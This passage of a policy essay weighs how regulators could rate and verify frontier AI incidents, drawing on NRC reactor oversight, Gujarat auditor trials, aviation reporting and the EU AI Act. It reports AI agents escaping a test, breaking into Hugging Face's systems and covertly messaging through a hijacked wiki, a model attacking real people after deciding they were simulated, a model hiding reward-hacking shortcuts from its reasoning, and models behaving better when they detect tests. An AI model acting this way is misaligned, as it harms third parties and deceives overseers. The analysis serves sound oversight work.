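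OpenAI's time depends heavily on when the clock stops. If it stopped when anyone at the company first noticed something, OpenAI's time would be only a few days, because one team saw the activity in late May. A company would then get credit for noticing a problem even if it did nothing about it.

One entry could change OpenAI's color. On July 19 the agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and reached some of its secret credentials. If a review panel concluded that the weights were no longer safe at that point, only one barrier would be left and the incident would be Red. The panel would be arguing about what an administrator of that cluster could have reached, which engineers can investigate, whereas nobody can investigate whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 200,000.

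Barriers should count separately only if they can fail separately. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation led them to the same conclusion. A company that relied on these monitors and the model's judgment would have had only one barrier, and the chart would need a rule for such cases. Shared failures may become more likely if, as the UN panel fears, agents learn to plan around safeguards.

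The chart also departs from the NRC's draft rule against adding up security mistakes. OpenAI's reduced safeguards, missing monitors and slow response might each have been rated Green or White. Together they let agents work inside another company's systems for days, so a regulator that rated them one by one would miss most of the danger.

A rating would still come after the event, and a Yellow would have brought inspectors to OpenAI only when the break-in was over. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that could have prompted action earlier. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of June 27 was true, so if it had fallen into that class, the test should have stopped 13 days before the agents found the credentials. This rule is a form of predetermined escalation that works within minutes and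 requires no estimate of risk beyond deciding which alerts are severe.

### Does the chart bring judgment back?

Critics could call the chart subjective, as they did the NRC's old grades. Somebody has to choose the six barriers and draw the lines between the colors, and counting the barriers gives a monitor the same weight as a sandbox. Inspectors must also decide whether a late warning counts as a failure, and a company facing a Red would contest every row. Readers may also infer too much from the colors, since nobody has shown that a Yellow from this chart is as dangerous as a Yellow at a reactor.

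The last point is correct, and a regulator should say so when it publishes a rating. The regulator can partly answer the others by making the largest judgments once, in public, before it knows which company they will affect. Inspectors then have a short list of factual questions to answer, and two who disagree can point to the row where they differ. The NRC has moved in this direction. Its May 2026 rules added screening questions and numerical limits to make early decisions less subjective, and a review board has to settle disagreements among staff about how to screen a problem. For AI, calculating the risk would involve at least as much judgment, hidden in the experts' estimates.

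Disputes about a model's motives also affect the chart less. Anthropic first called its incidents mostly operational and later found serious misalignment in them, but this would not have changed any of its entries in the table.

Those entries are only as reliable as the investigation behind them. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published an independent report on the OpenAI incident on the same day as the company's own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had noted in advance that METR's review would be brief and would answer specific questions without a full search for root causes. When the reports came out, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff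 for eight weeks, which the two can extend. The NRC would not assign a color based on a company's account alone, and an AI regulator would need inspectors who could read the logs.

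## Can self-reported indicators be trusted?

A company can give a regulator honest figures and still mislead it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions. A model trained this way can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it.

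Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very probably made the model mention them less.

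Suppose 100 of the model's solutions used a shortcut at the start, 11 of them silently. If shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent, about four times as many silent shortcuts as before. A regulator that counted mentions of shortcuts would have recorded a 61% improvement. Google's run was small and did not feed into any product, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

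The indicator failed because training influenced it, not because anyone at Google distorted a number. An auditor can catch distorted figures by repeating the measurement, but a second count of the mentions would have been just as reassuring as the first. A repeated test would also give the same reassuring result if the model recognizes the test and behaves better because of it.

### When training pushes on the indicator

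Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. The industry representatives made a similar point about the scram count when they worried that reactor operators would hesitate to press the shutdown button. An operator who hesitates knows that he is protecting the plant's score, but training changes a model in whatever way raises its score, and the developer may not notice for months.

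Google gave the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A regulator should be equally careful, because if a high rate of admitted shortcuts triggered inspections, developers would have a reason to train the admissions away, and the regulator would lose one of its better sources of information. It could collect the rate without acting on it, and base its responses on what the model's solutions do.

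Counting bad solutions directly is harder than searching the reasoning for certain words. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) refined its monitor for cheating several times and checked it against examples people had identified. It still treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

Written reasoning is also becoming less useful even without a misplaced penalty. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to do so. The institute adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace written reasoning. In the technical report behind that account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors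 catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Some problems go unreported because no one has yet developed a way to measure them. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling its visible reasoning, and that no one knew this at its release because the relevant test did not exist. A fixed list of indicators would not have included this ability.

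### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. In 96% of cases in UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

That figure is weak evidence of how the model would have behaved otherwise. Anthropic used a stricter measure. Its investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored from 1 to 10 how much test awareness had shaped the model's behavior. A score of 6 or more means that the investigators could connect the awareness to a particular choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. A model can suspect a test almost every time while the suspicion affects its behavior less than half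 the time, although the two figures come from different sets of tests.

A regulator most needs to know how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior, and outsiders can sometimes measure this directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models an artificial task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

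| Model | Took the shortcut, no added line | Took the shortcut, told it was a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If a regulator set a threshold of 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass or fail depending on a single sentence. Across a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary coding task whose grading had exploitable flaws, and peralice suspects that it has mostly improved at avoiding recognizable traps. The work took a couple of days and covers few tasks, and peralice calls it very tentative. The design is still good for a regulator because it needs no access to the model's internals. A developer could report both columns, and the gap between them would itself be an indicator.

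The gap would face the same pressure as any other target. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how people are grading or overseeing it, and warns that this reasoning may not remain legible in what the model writes. A developer that trained its models to stop mentioning tests could report falling evaluation awareness even though the models still recognized tests as often as before.

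Developers may also be tempted to excuse a model's bad conduct because the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran versions of the UK hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had targeted real people. The model often reasoned, on grounds that did not hold up, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and recommend counting such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This rule is easy to write into an indicator, which would count the attack whatever the model believed.

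Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behavior. A regulator seeking reassurance has to look mainly at records of ordinary use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. The company keeps those records, so the regulator still has to judge whether it can believe the company.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The best experiment on this question took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator for two years to test whether changing this arrangement would change the reports.

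Researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a new audit system, and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the regulator's partners assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and remeasured the same chimneys and drains. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

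Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, the soot and dust in the air. The engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings were also bunched just under the limit, where there were few true readings. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a non-compliant plant as compliant.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator later adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

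The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Randomly assigning auditors might not have worked on its own if they had still earned the same for an invented reading as for a real one. The trial does show that a conflict of interest can make an indicator almost useless, and that correcting the conflict can reduce the harm the indicator is meant to measure.

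AI evaluators have a different conflict, because the developer can limit what they see and influence what they publish. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, using the same kind of connection that customers use and some extra information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses stricter terms for another METR review. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

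Both disclosures are to the evaluators' credit, and nothing in them suggests that METR slanted its results. But readers see only the reviews that a company did not veto, and even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to phrase things gently if it hopes to be invited back. A central fund would solve only part of the problem, because it would remove the dependence on fees that auditors had in Gujarat but not METR's dependence on developers for access. Someone other than the developer would also have to decide which evaluators get access and what they see.

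Random assignment would also be harder with AI. Gujarat had many auditors who could sample chimney emissions, but few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and each deals with the same handful of companies. A regulator could still rotate evaluators, or give two of them the same task without telling either what the other found. Some American bills and state laws include audit duties, and legislators could settle these details in such laws.

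### Punishing companies for what they report

A company may also keep its figures low by not looking for problems. Suppose that an AI developer must pay $10 million for every serious incident, and that an incident it keeps quiet has a 10% chance of coming out some other way. Silence then costs it $1 million on average, and a report costs $10 million. A company that cares only about money will report when:

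penalty for a reported incident < chance that it comes out anyway × penalty for a hidden one

With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine for a hidden incident would have to exceed $100 million. If the regulator reduced the fine for a reported incident to $2 million, the fine for a hidden one would only have to exceed $20 million. If it waived the fine for reported incidents, any penalty for hiding one would be enough. The NRC reasoned similarly when it stopped counting White findings that plants identify themselves.

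The formula applies only to incidents the developer knows about. A developer that never searched its logs has hidden nothing, so a penalty for concealment does not apply to it. The duty to search therefore has to be separate from the duty to report, and the regulator has to check whether a search was capable of finding incidents.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a reporting program for pilots, controllers and mechanics in 1975, and soon concluded that people would report more freely to someone who could not punish them. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf, removing names and other identifying details before it shares a report. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or license suspension for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover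 deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or people with another violation in the previous five years.

Under a program for airlines, the FAA forgoes a civil penalty if the company discloses an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops it immediately and makes a lasting fix. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 of its planes. It kept flying them for another nine days, and the FAA supervisor in charge knew this but did not insist that it stop, as the program required. Six of the planes turned out to have cracks. In 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

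NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. If a regulator grants immunity to encourage reports, it cannot also tighten oversight when they exceed a set number without again giving companies a reason to send fewer. An AI regulator would therefore need one channel for protected reports, from which everyone could learn, and another for indicators it can verify itself, such as overdue repairs. Only the verifiable indicators would trigger a response.

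### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what outsiders know about a developer comes from its employees, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely they can speak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public on October 1. The three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on October 8, and the company answered the next day.

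OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, but gave no further detail.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The letter says that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. They also fear that how OpenAI has talked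 about the case has discouraged former colleagues from disagreeing openly.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers' account is more specific, but it is only their side, and a company does have secrets worth protecting. Details of a model's security could help someone steal it, and details of its biological knowledge could help someone build a weapon. But employees who read about the case learn that talking to an outside evaluator can lead to an investigation, without learning what they are allowed to say. Even if OpenAI's decision was justified, that is enough to make employees careful about talking to evaluators.

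A regulator could publish in advance what staff may tell an approved evaluator and which details they must leave out, and let someone outside the company decide disputed cases. Nuclear workers already have some protection of this kind, since punishing an employee who raises a safety concern is one of the offenses for which the NRC still issues fines. The rule should protect only communication through the approved channel, so that a company can still dismiss someone who leaks its secrets.

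### Checking the figures

Raw logs are the most useful thing a regulator can ask for, because falsifying millions of records takes more work than adjusting one summary figure. Preparing them for an outsider can also help a company find what it missed. Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR when it discovered the set that its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed. In its later search of 481 million transcripts, a simple filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

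No regulator could read that many transcripts, and a small random sample would probably miss rare incidents. If three of 141,000 transcripts contain an incident, a random sample of 1,000 has a 2% chance of including any of them. The regulator could instead plant 50 artificial incidents in a copy of the logs and ask the company to repeat its search. If the search finds 45, it probably catches about 90% of similar incidents, although real ones may be harder to recognize.

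Random samples are much better for checking a reported rate. Suppose a developer reports that 2% of attacks get past its safeguards, and the regulator's own testers repeat 200 attacks chosen at random. If the reported figure is right, about four should succeed. If the regulator opened an inquiry at nine or more successes, it would wrongly suspect an honest developer about 2% of the time, but would catch one whose true rate was 6% about 85% of the time.

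Random selection is less useful for deciding whom to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the inspections of some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance barely improved. The regulator's inspectors were already good at guessing which plants were the worst, and the study estimated that the visits they chose themselves produced three times as much abatement as the same number of random ones. There are only five or so frontier developers, so a regulator can visit all of them. Inspectors should be free to follow their suspicions during those visits, but the figures they check should be chosen at random.

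Logs have limits too. The regulator needs a rule on how long companies must keep them, since OpenAI erased its agents' message board when it rebuilt the service that held it. Logs also contain customers' private conversations, which a regulator would have to protect. A log of a model like the one in Google's run would contain the shortcut in the code but no admission of it in the reasoning, so a reader would have to understand the code to notice the shortcut.

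### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Jurkovic and colleagues, who began their review before Anthropic's announcement, did not have this access and expect different terms in future. METR's work on Mythos 5.2 shows the difference that access makes. METR finished its observations on September 23, using little more than the model itself. It now refers readers who want a broader picture to a later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information.

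The main argument for continuous supervision is that periodic reviews miss whatever happens between them. An evaluator who spends one week per quarter at a company is there for about 8% of the year. OpenAI's agents were loose, on and off, for 54 days, and the most important decision was made in about a day, when the company let the test continue after the June alert. A resident evaluator could have seen the alert, asked the team that had noticed strange traffic in May, and possibly connected the two. The company also knows when a periodic review is coming and can tidy up for it.

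UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. A visiting evaluator can audit models reasonably well, but monitoring and investigation depend on knowing how a company's systems normally behave, and learning this takes time on site.

Placing an evaluator inside a company does not guarantee that warnings will be understood or acted on. OpenAI's own staff saw the June alert and misjudged it, and an outsider might have trusted their explanation. The dedicated team supervising Silicon Valley Bank found many of its problems but still moved slowly. People who work alongside a company's staff for years may also come to see things as the staff do, which is one reason the NRC moves its resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years.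 An AI regulator could rotate evaluators faster, though each newcomer would need months to learn the systems. It could also have the most severe alerts sent automatically to the evaluator and someone outside the company at the same time, so that no one has to decide whether to report them.

A developer that has volunteered to admit evaluators can also change its mind, or interpret its promise of access narrowly when a request is inconvenient. Federal rules, by contrast, require reactor owners to give resident inspectors immediate access, equivalent to that of regular plant employees, and forbid staff to tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived.

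## The EU's regime for models with systemic risk

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents from AI developers, test their models and fine them. Its AI Office exercises these powers under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The strictest part of the Act covers models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. That part has a numerical threshold, reporting duties and powers that increase in steps, so it resembles the NRC's process more closely than any other frontier AI law now in force.

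### Which models it covers

Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model belongs in this class once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train it. As an illustration, 20,000 chips that each complete 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second would pass the threshold in less than two weeks:

10^25 ÷ (20,000 × 5 × 10^14) = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

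The count also includes computing that the developer uses to improve the model before release, such as generating artificial training data and fine-tuning.

The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice should often arrive before the model is finished. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject its argument.

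The Commission can also designate a model that was trained with less computing power. It weighs criteria listed in an annex to the Act, such as the model's benchmark results, the size of its training data and the number of its users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a large reach. The developer can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation.

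Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer knows the figure in advance and can hardly dispute it. But it is a poor measure of danger and does not measure how well the company manages that danger. The threshold serves the same purpose as a reactor license, which determines who falls under the NRC, and it includes nothing like the scram count. It also has only one step, so developers have the same legal duties for a model trained with 100 times the threshold as for one that barely exceeds it.

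### Tiers that the developer defines

Article 55 gives developers of these models four more duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion. The article does not specify any test scores or failure rates.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they meet their duties, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

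The Code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines its own tiers, which must be measurable and refer to what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. The developer also describes the safeguards it will need at each tier and estimates when it will reach the next one.

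Suppose developer A sets its cyberattack tier at a score of 60% on a hacking test, and developer B sets its tier at 85%. A model that scores 70% would need stronger safeguards at A but not at B. Both companies could be following the Code, provided each had justified its number. The AI Office can tell B that its justification is weak, but it has no figure of its own to compare with B's. The NRC, by contrast, sets the thresholds for scrams itself, and plants must follow them even if they find them too strict.

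Some companies may struggle to define their own tiers. Signatories to the Code are expected to define measurable tiers, but Anthropic, a signatory, admits that it cannot fully specify its thresholds in advance.

The Code attaches a consequence to the tiers. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again. The escalation is therefore set in advance, but the company itself decides whether the condition is met. Outside evaluators provide a partial check, which the Code requires unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

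The developer sends the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of adopting it, and a written report on each model by the time of release. For its most capable models, it updates that report at least every six months. NRC plants report figures quarterly under common definitions, so anyone can compare them, but model reports that use different tiers and tests are much harder to compare.

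### Deadlines for incidents

Incident reporting is the most sharply graded part of the regime. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines in days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
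| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the reporting deadlines.

The table's order does not quite follow severity, since a death is worse than most cyberattacks. The likely reason is that other organizations can still act on early news of a breach or a power failure. The Code also covers more here than the Act, whose definition of a serious incident includes the other kinds of harm in the table but does not list cyberattacks as such.

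Under these rules, OpenAI would have had until about July 24 to report the break-in at Hugging Face, if the reporting period began with the alert of July 19. A report carried by Euronext quotes Commission officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before their incidents became public. The timing is less clear in a related case. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. The company has since filed an incident report, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson would not say when.

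A reporting deadline that runs from when the developer learns of incidents favors developers that are slow to detect them. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, so a report that month would not have been late. Only a separate duty to search for incidents would fix this.

The reporting deadline depends on the kind of incident, but the Commission's obligations do not. Reports due within two days and those due within 15 days go to the same office, and neither kind requires it to carry out an inspection.

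### The Commission's powers

The AI Office starts with technical compliance dialogues with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as a "first tool of choice". The formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough, much as in the enforcement pyramid. Christoph describes these powers as designed to escalate in sequence. The Act sets some conditions for each step.

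| Power | What the Commission needs first |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | A stated purpose, such as checking compliance |
| Evaluate the model, with access that can extend to source code (Article 92) | Too little information from its requests, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Request measures that reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
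| Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | A judgment that this is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the developer (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, after the company has had a chance to respond |

These conditions limit when the Commission may act but don't oblige it to. If OpenAI's answers are inadequate, the Commission may evaluate one of its models, ask again, or do nothing. A White finding at a reactor, by contrast, commits the NRC to a supplemental inspection.

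The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request measures to reduce risk, but Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall. A court would presumably ask why a milder step would not have worked, since EU institutions have to act proportionately. Even so, a company can't tell from the Act how bad its conduct would have to be before it lost the right to sell its model in the EU.

The two regimes differ least in their most severe responses, since the NRC's matrix also leaves shutdown orders to the agency's judgment. They differ most at the lower levels, where the NRC has fixed nearly everything in advance and the Commission almost nothing.

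A developer can end a case by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule for severe alerts voluntarily and could drop it. If the Commission accepted the rule as a commitment, OpenAI could be fined for dropping it. Similarly, under the Action Matrix, a letter records the promises of a plant in Column 4.

Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 as adopted in 2024 applies the same ceiling to companies that ignore an information request or refuse access to a model, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million for these offenses.

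Whether a fine of 3% of turnover would deter a large developer depends on what the developer has to gain. In the earlier hypothetical case, a company stood to gain $1 billion from releasing a model before its tests were finished, and only a sanction above $2 billion would stop it. A 3% fine is that large only if the company's turnover exceeds about $67 billion, or about $133 billion if the company thinks the Commission will follow through half the time. The ceiling also lags behind growth, so for a company whose revenue has tripled in a year, the maximum fine is 1% of current revenue. The threat of losing the European market is probably a stronger deterrent, if companies believe it.

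### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act gives one outside body, the scientific panel, a formal way to prompt the Commission. The panel has 60 independent experts, who serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity, according to the European Commission. Its members include Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Wisakanto, first author of the paper that tried to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI.

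The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class but has not been classified as such. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

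An alert is therefore the closest thing in the Act to a trigger, and it is useful because it comes from people who work for neither the developer nor the Commission. It would be stronger if the Commission had to respond publicly to each alert within a set time, even if only to say that it would take no action.

The panel that issues the alerts was also appointed late. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel to monitor models in the year before its own enforcement powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, about two months before that year ended.

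When enforcement began, the AI Office opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI developers and a separate channel for companies that build products on the developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The tool at least gives someone in the position of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed a place to report a concern.

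### The two regimes part by part

| Part | Action Matrix and the inspections behind it | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who falls under it | Every licensed power reactor | Models above 10^25 operations, and any the Commission designates |
| Regular reports | Seventeen indicators per reactor, every quarter | A report per model at release, then at least every six months for the most capable |
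| Who sets the thresholds | The NRC | The developer, which must justify them |
| Routine checks | Baseline inspection and resident inspectors | Dialogues with the AI Office, with no minimum |
| Rating of a problem | Green, White, Yellow or Red | None |
| Response to a worse problem | A set type of extra inspection | Any power whose conditions are met |
| Outside prompt | None with a formal role in the matrix | Alerts from the scientific panel |
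| Strongest response | Order to shut down, at the NRC's discretion | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, at the Commission's discretion |
| Departing from the scheme | Written reasons, senior approval, publication | No fixed scheme to depart from |
| Getting back to normal | Passing the supplemental inspection | Binding commitments, or whatever the Commission accepts |

The lack of a severity rating matters most because, without one, the Commission has no public way to say that OpenAI's incident was worse than Anthropic's, or that either was worse than a late report. It therefore cannot tie a fixed response to each level of severity.

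Even with a table of responses, somebody would have to watch the companies. The NRC keeps at least two inspectors at every site. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

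### The first requests

The Commission first used its powers three weeks after it got them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first requests to August 24. The date fits an August 26 article on the news site Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed to the site that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week.

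Virkkunen described questions about how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI and secure the buildings that house them. Other questions concerned how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions on their Article 55 duties.

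A regulator could build indicators for three of these subjects (security, outside evaluation, and monitoring). A single round of written answers does not provide a baseline, but the AI Office could start to build one by asking the same questions every quarter and requiring answers in the same units.

Some accounts date the first requests to October, apparently because they merge two events. On October 14, Virkkunen mentioned the requests in a speech in Dublin, and Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent some to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The subjects Virkkunen listed match the August questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* shows that there was also a later round, about the summer's agent incidents. The panel contributed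 questions to it after a special meeting on October 9. The Commission has not said when it sent them.

In that round, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked for information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The first question is a good one because a company that has never searched its logs would have to search them to answer honestly.

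On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the Act reach a model that nobody can buy?

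Both incidents happened during internal company tests, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act's reporting rules therefore probably do not cover the OpenAI incident, the best-documented loss of control so far. The lawyers Euronews consulted raised the same objection.

The first of three replies concerns the facts. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so its developer had duties to secure it and report incidents. But OpenAI attributes most of what happened to a research model that it did not plan to release. This reply fails for that model, and the outcome of the two companies' cases could differ from model to model.

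The second reply is that the exemption ends once an escaped agent causes harm outside the laboratory, a view that Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, attributes to Commission officials. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives this some support. It excuses a company's own model from the rules when the company uses it purely for internal processes and this does not affect people's rights. Breaking into someone else's servers can hardly meet that condition. However, recitals guide how courts read a law and do not themselves create duties. Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape badly.

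The third reply is that the duty to assess risks already applied before the incidents. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is probably the Commission's best argument for models that were on the market when the tests took place, since it does not depend on where a laboratory ends. It is much weaker for a model that never reached the market.

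The companies' reading seems more natural for an unreleased research model, and the Commission's for a released one. That would be awkward, because developers use their strongest models internally before selling them, and increasingly use them to build the next ones. The law would then apply to a model only after the period when nobody outside the company was watching it.

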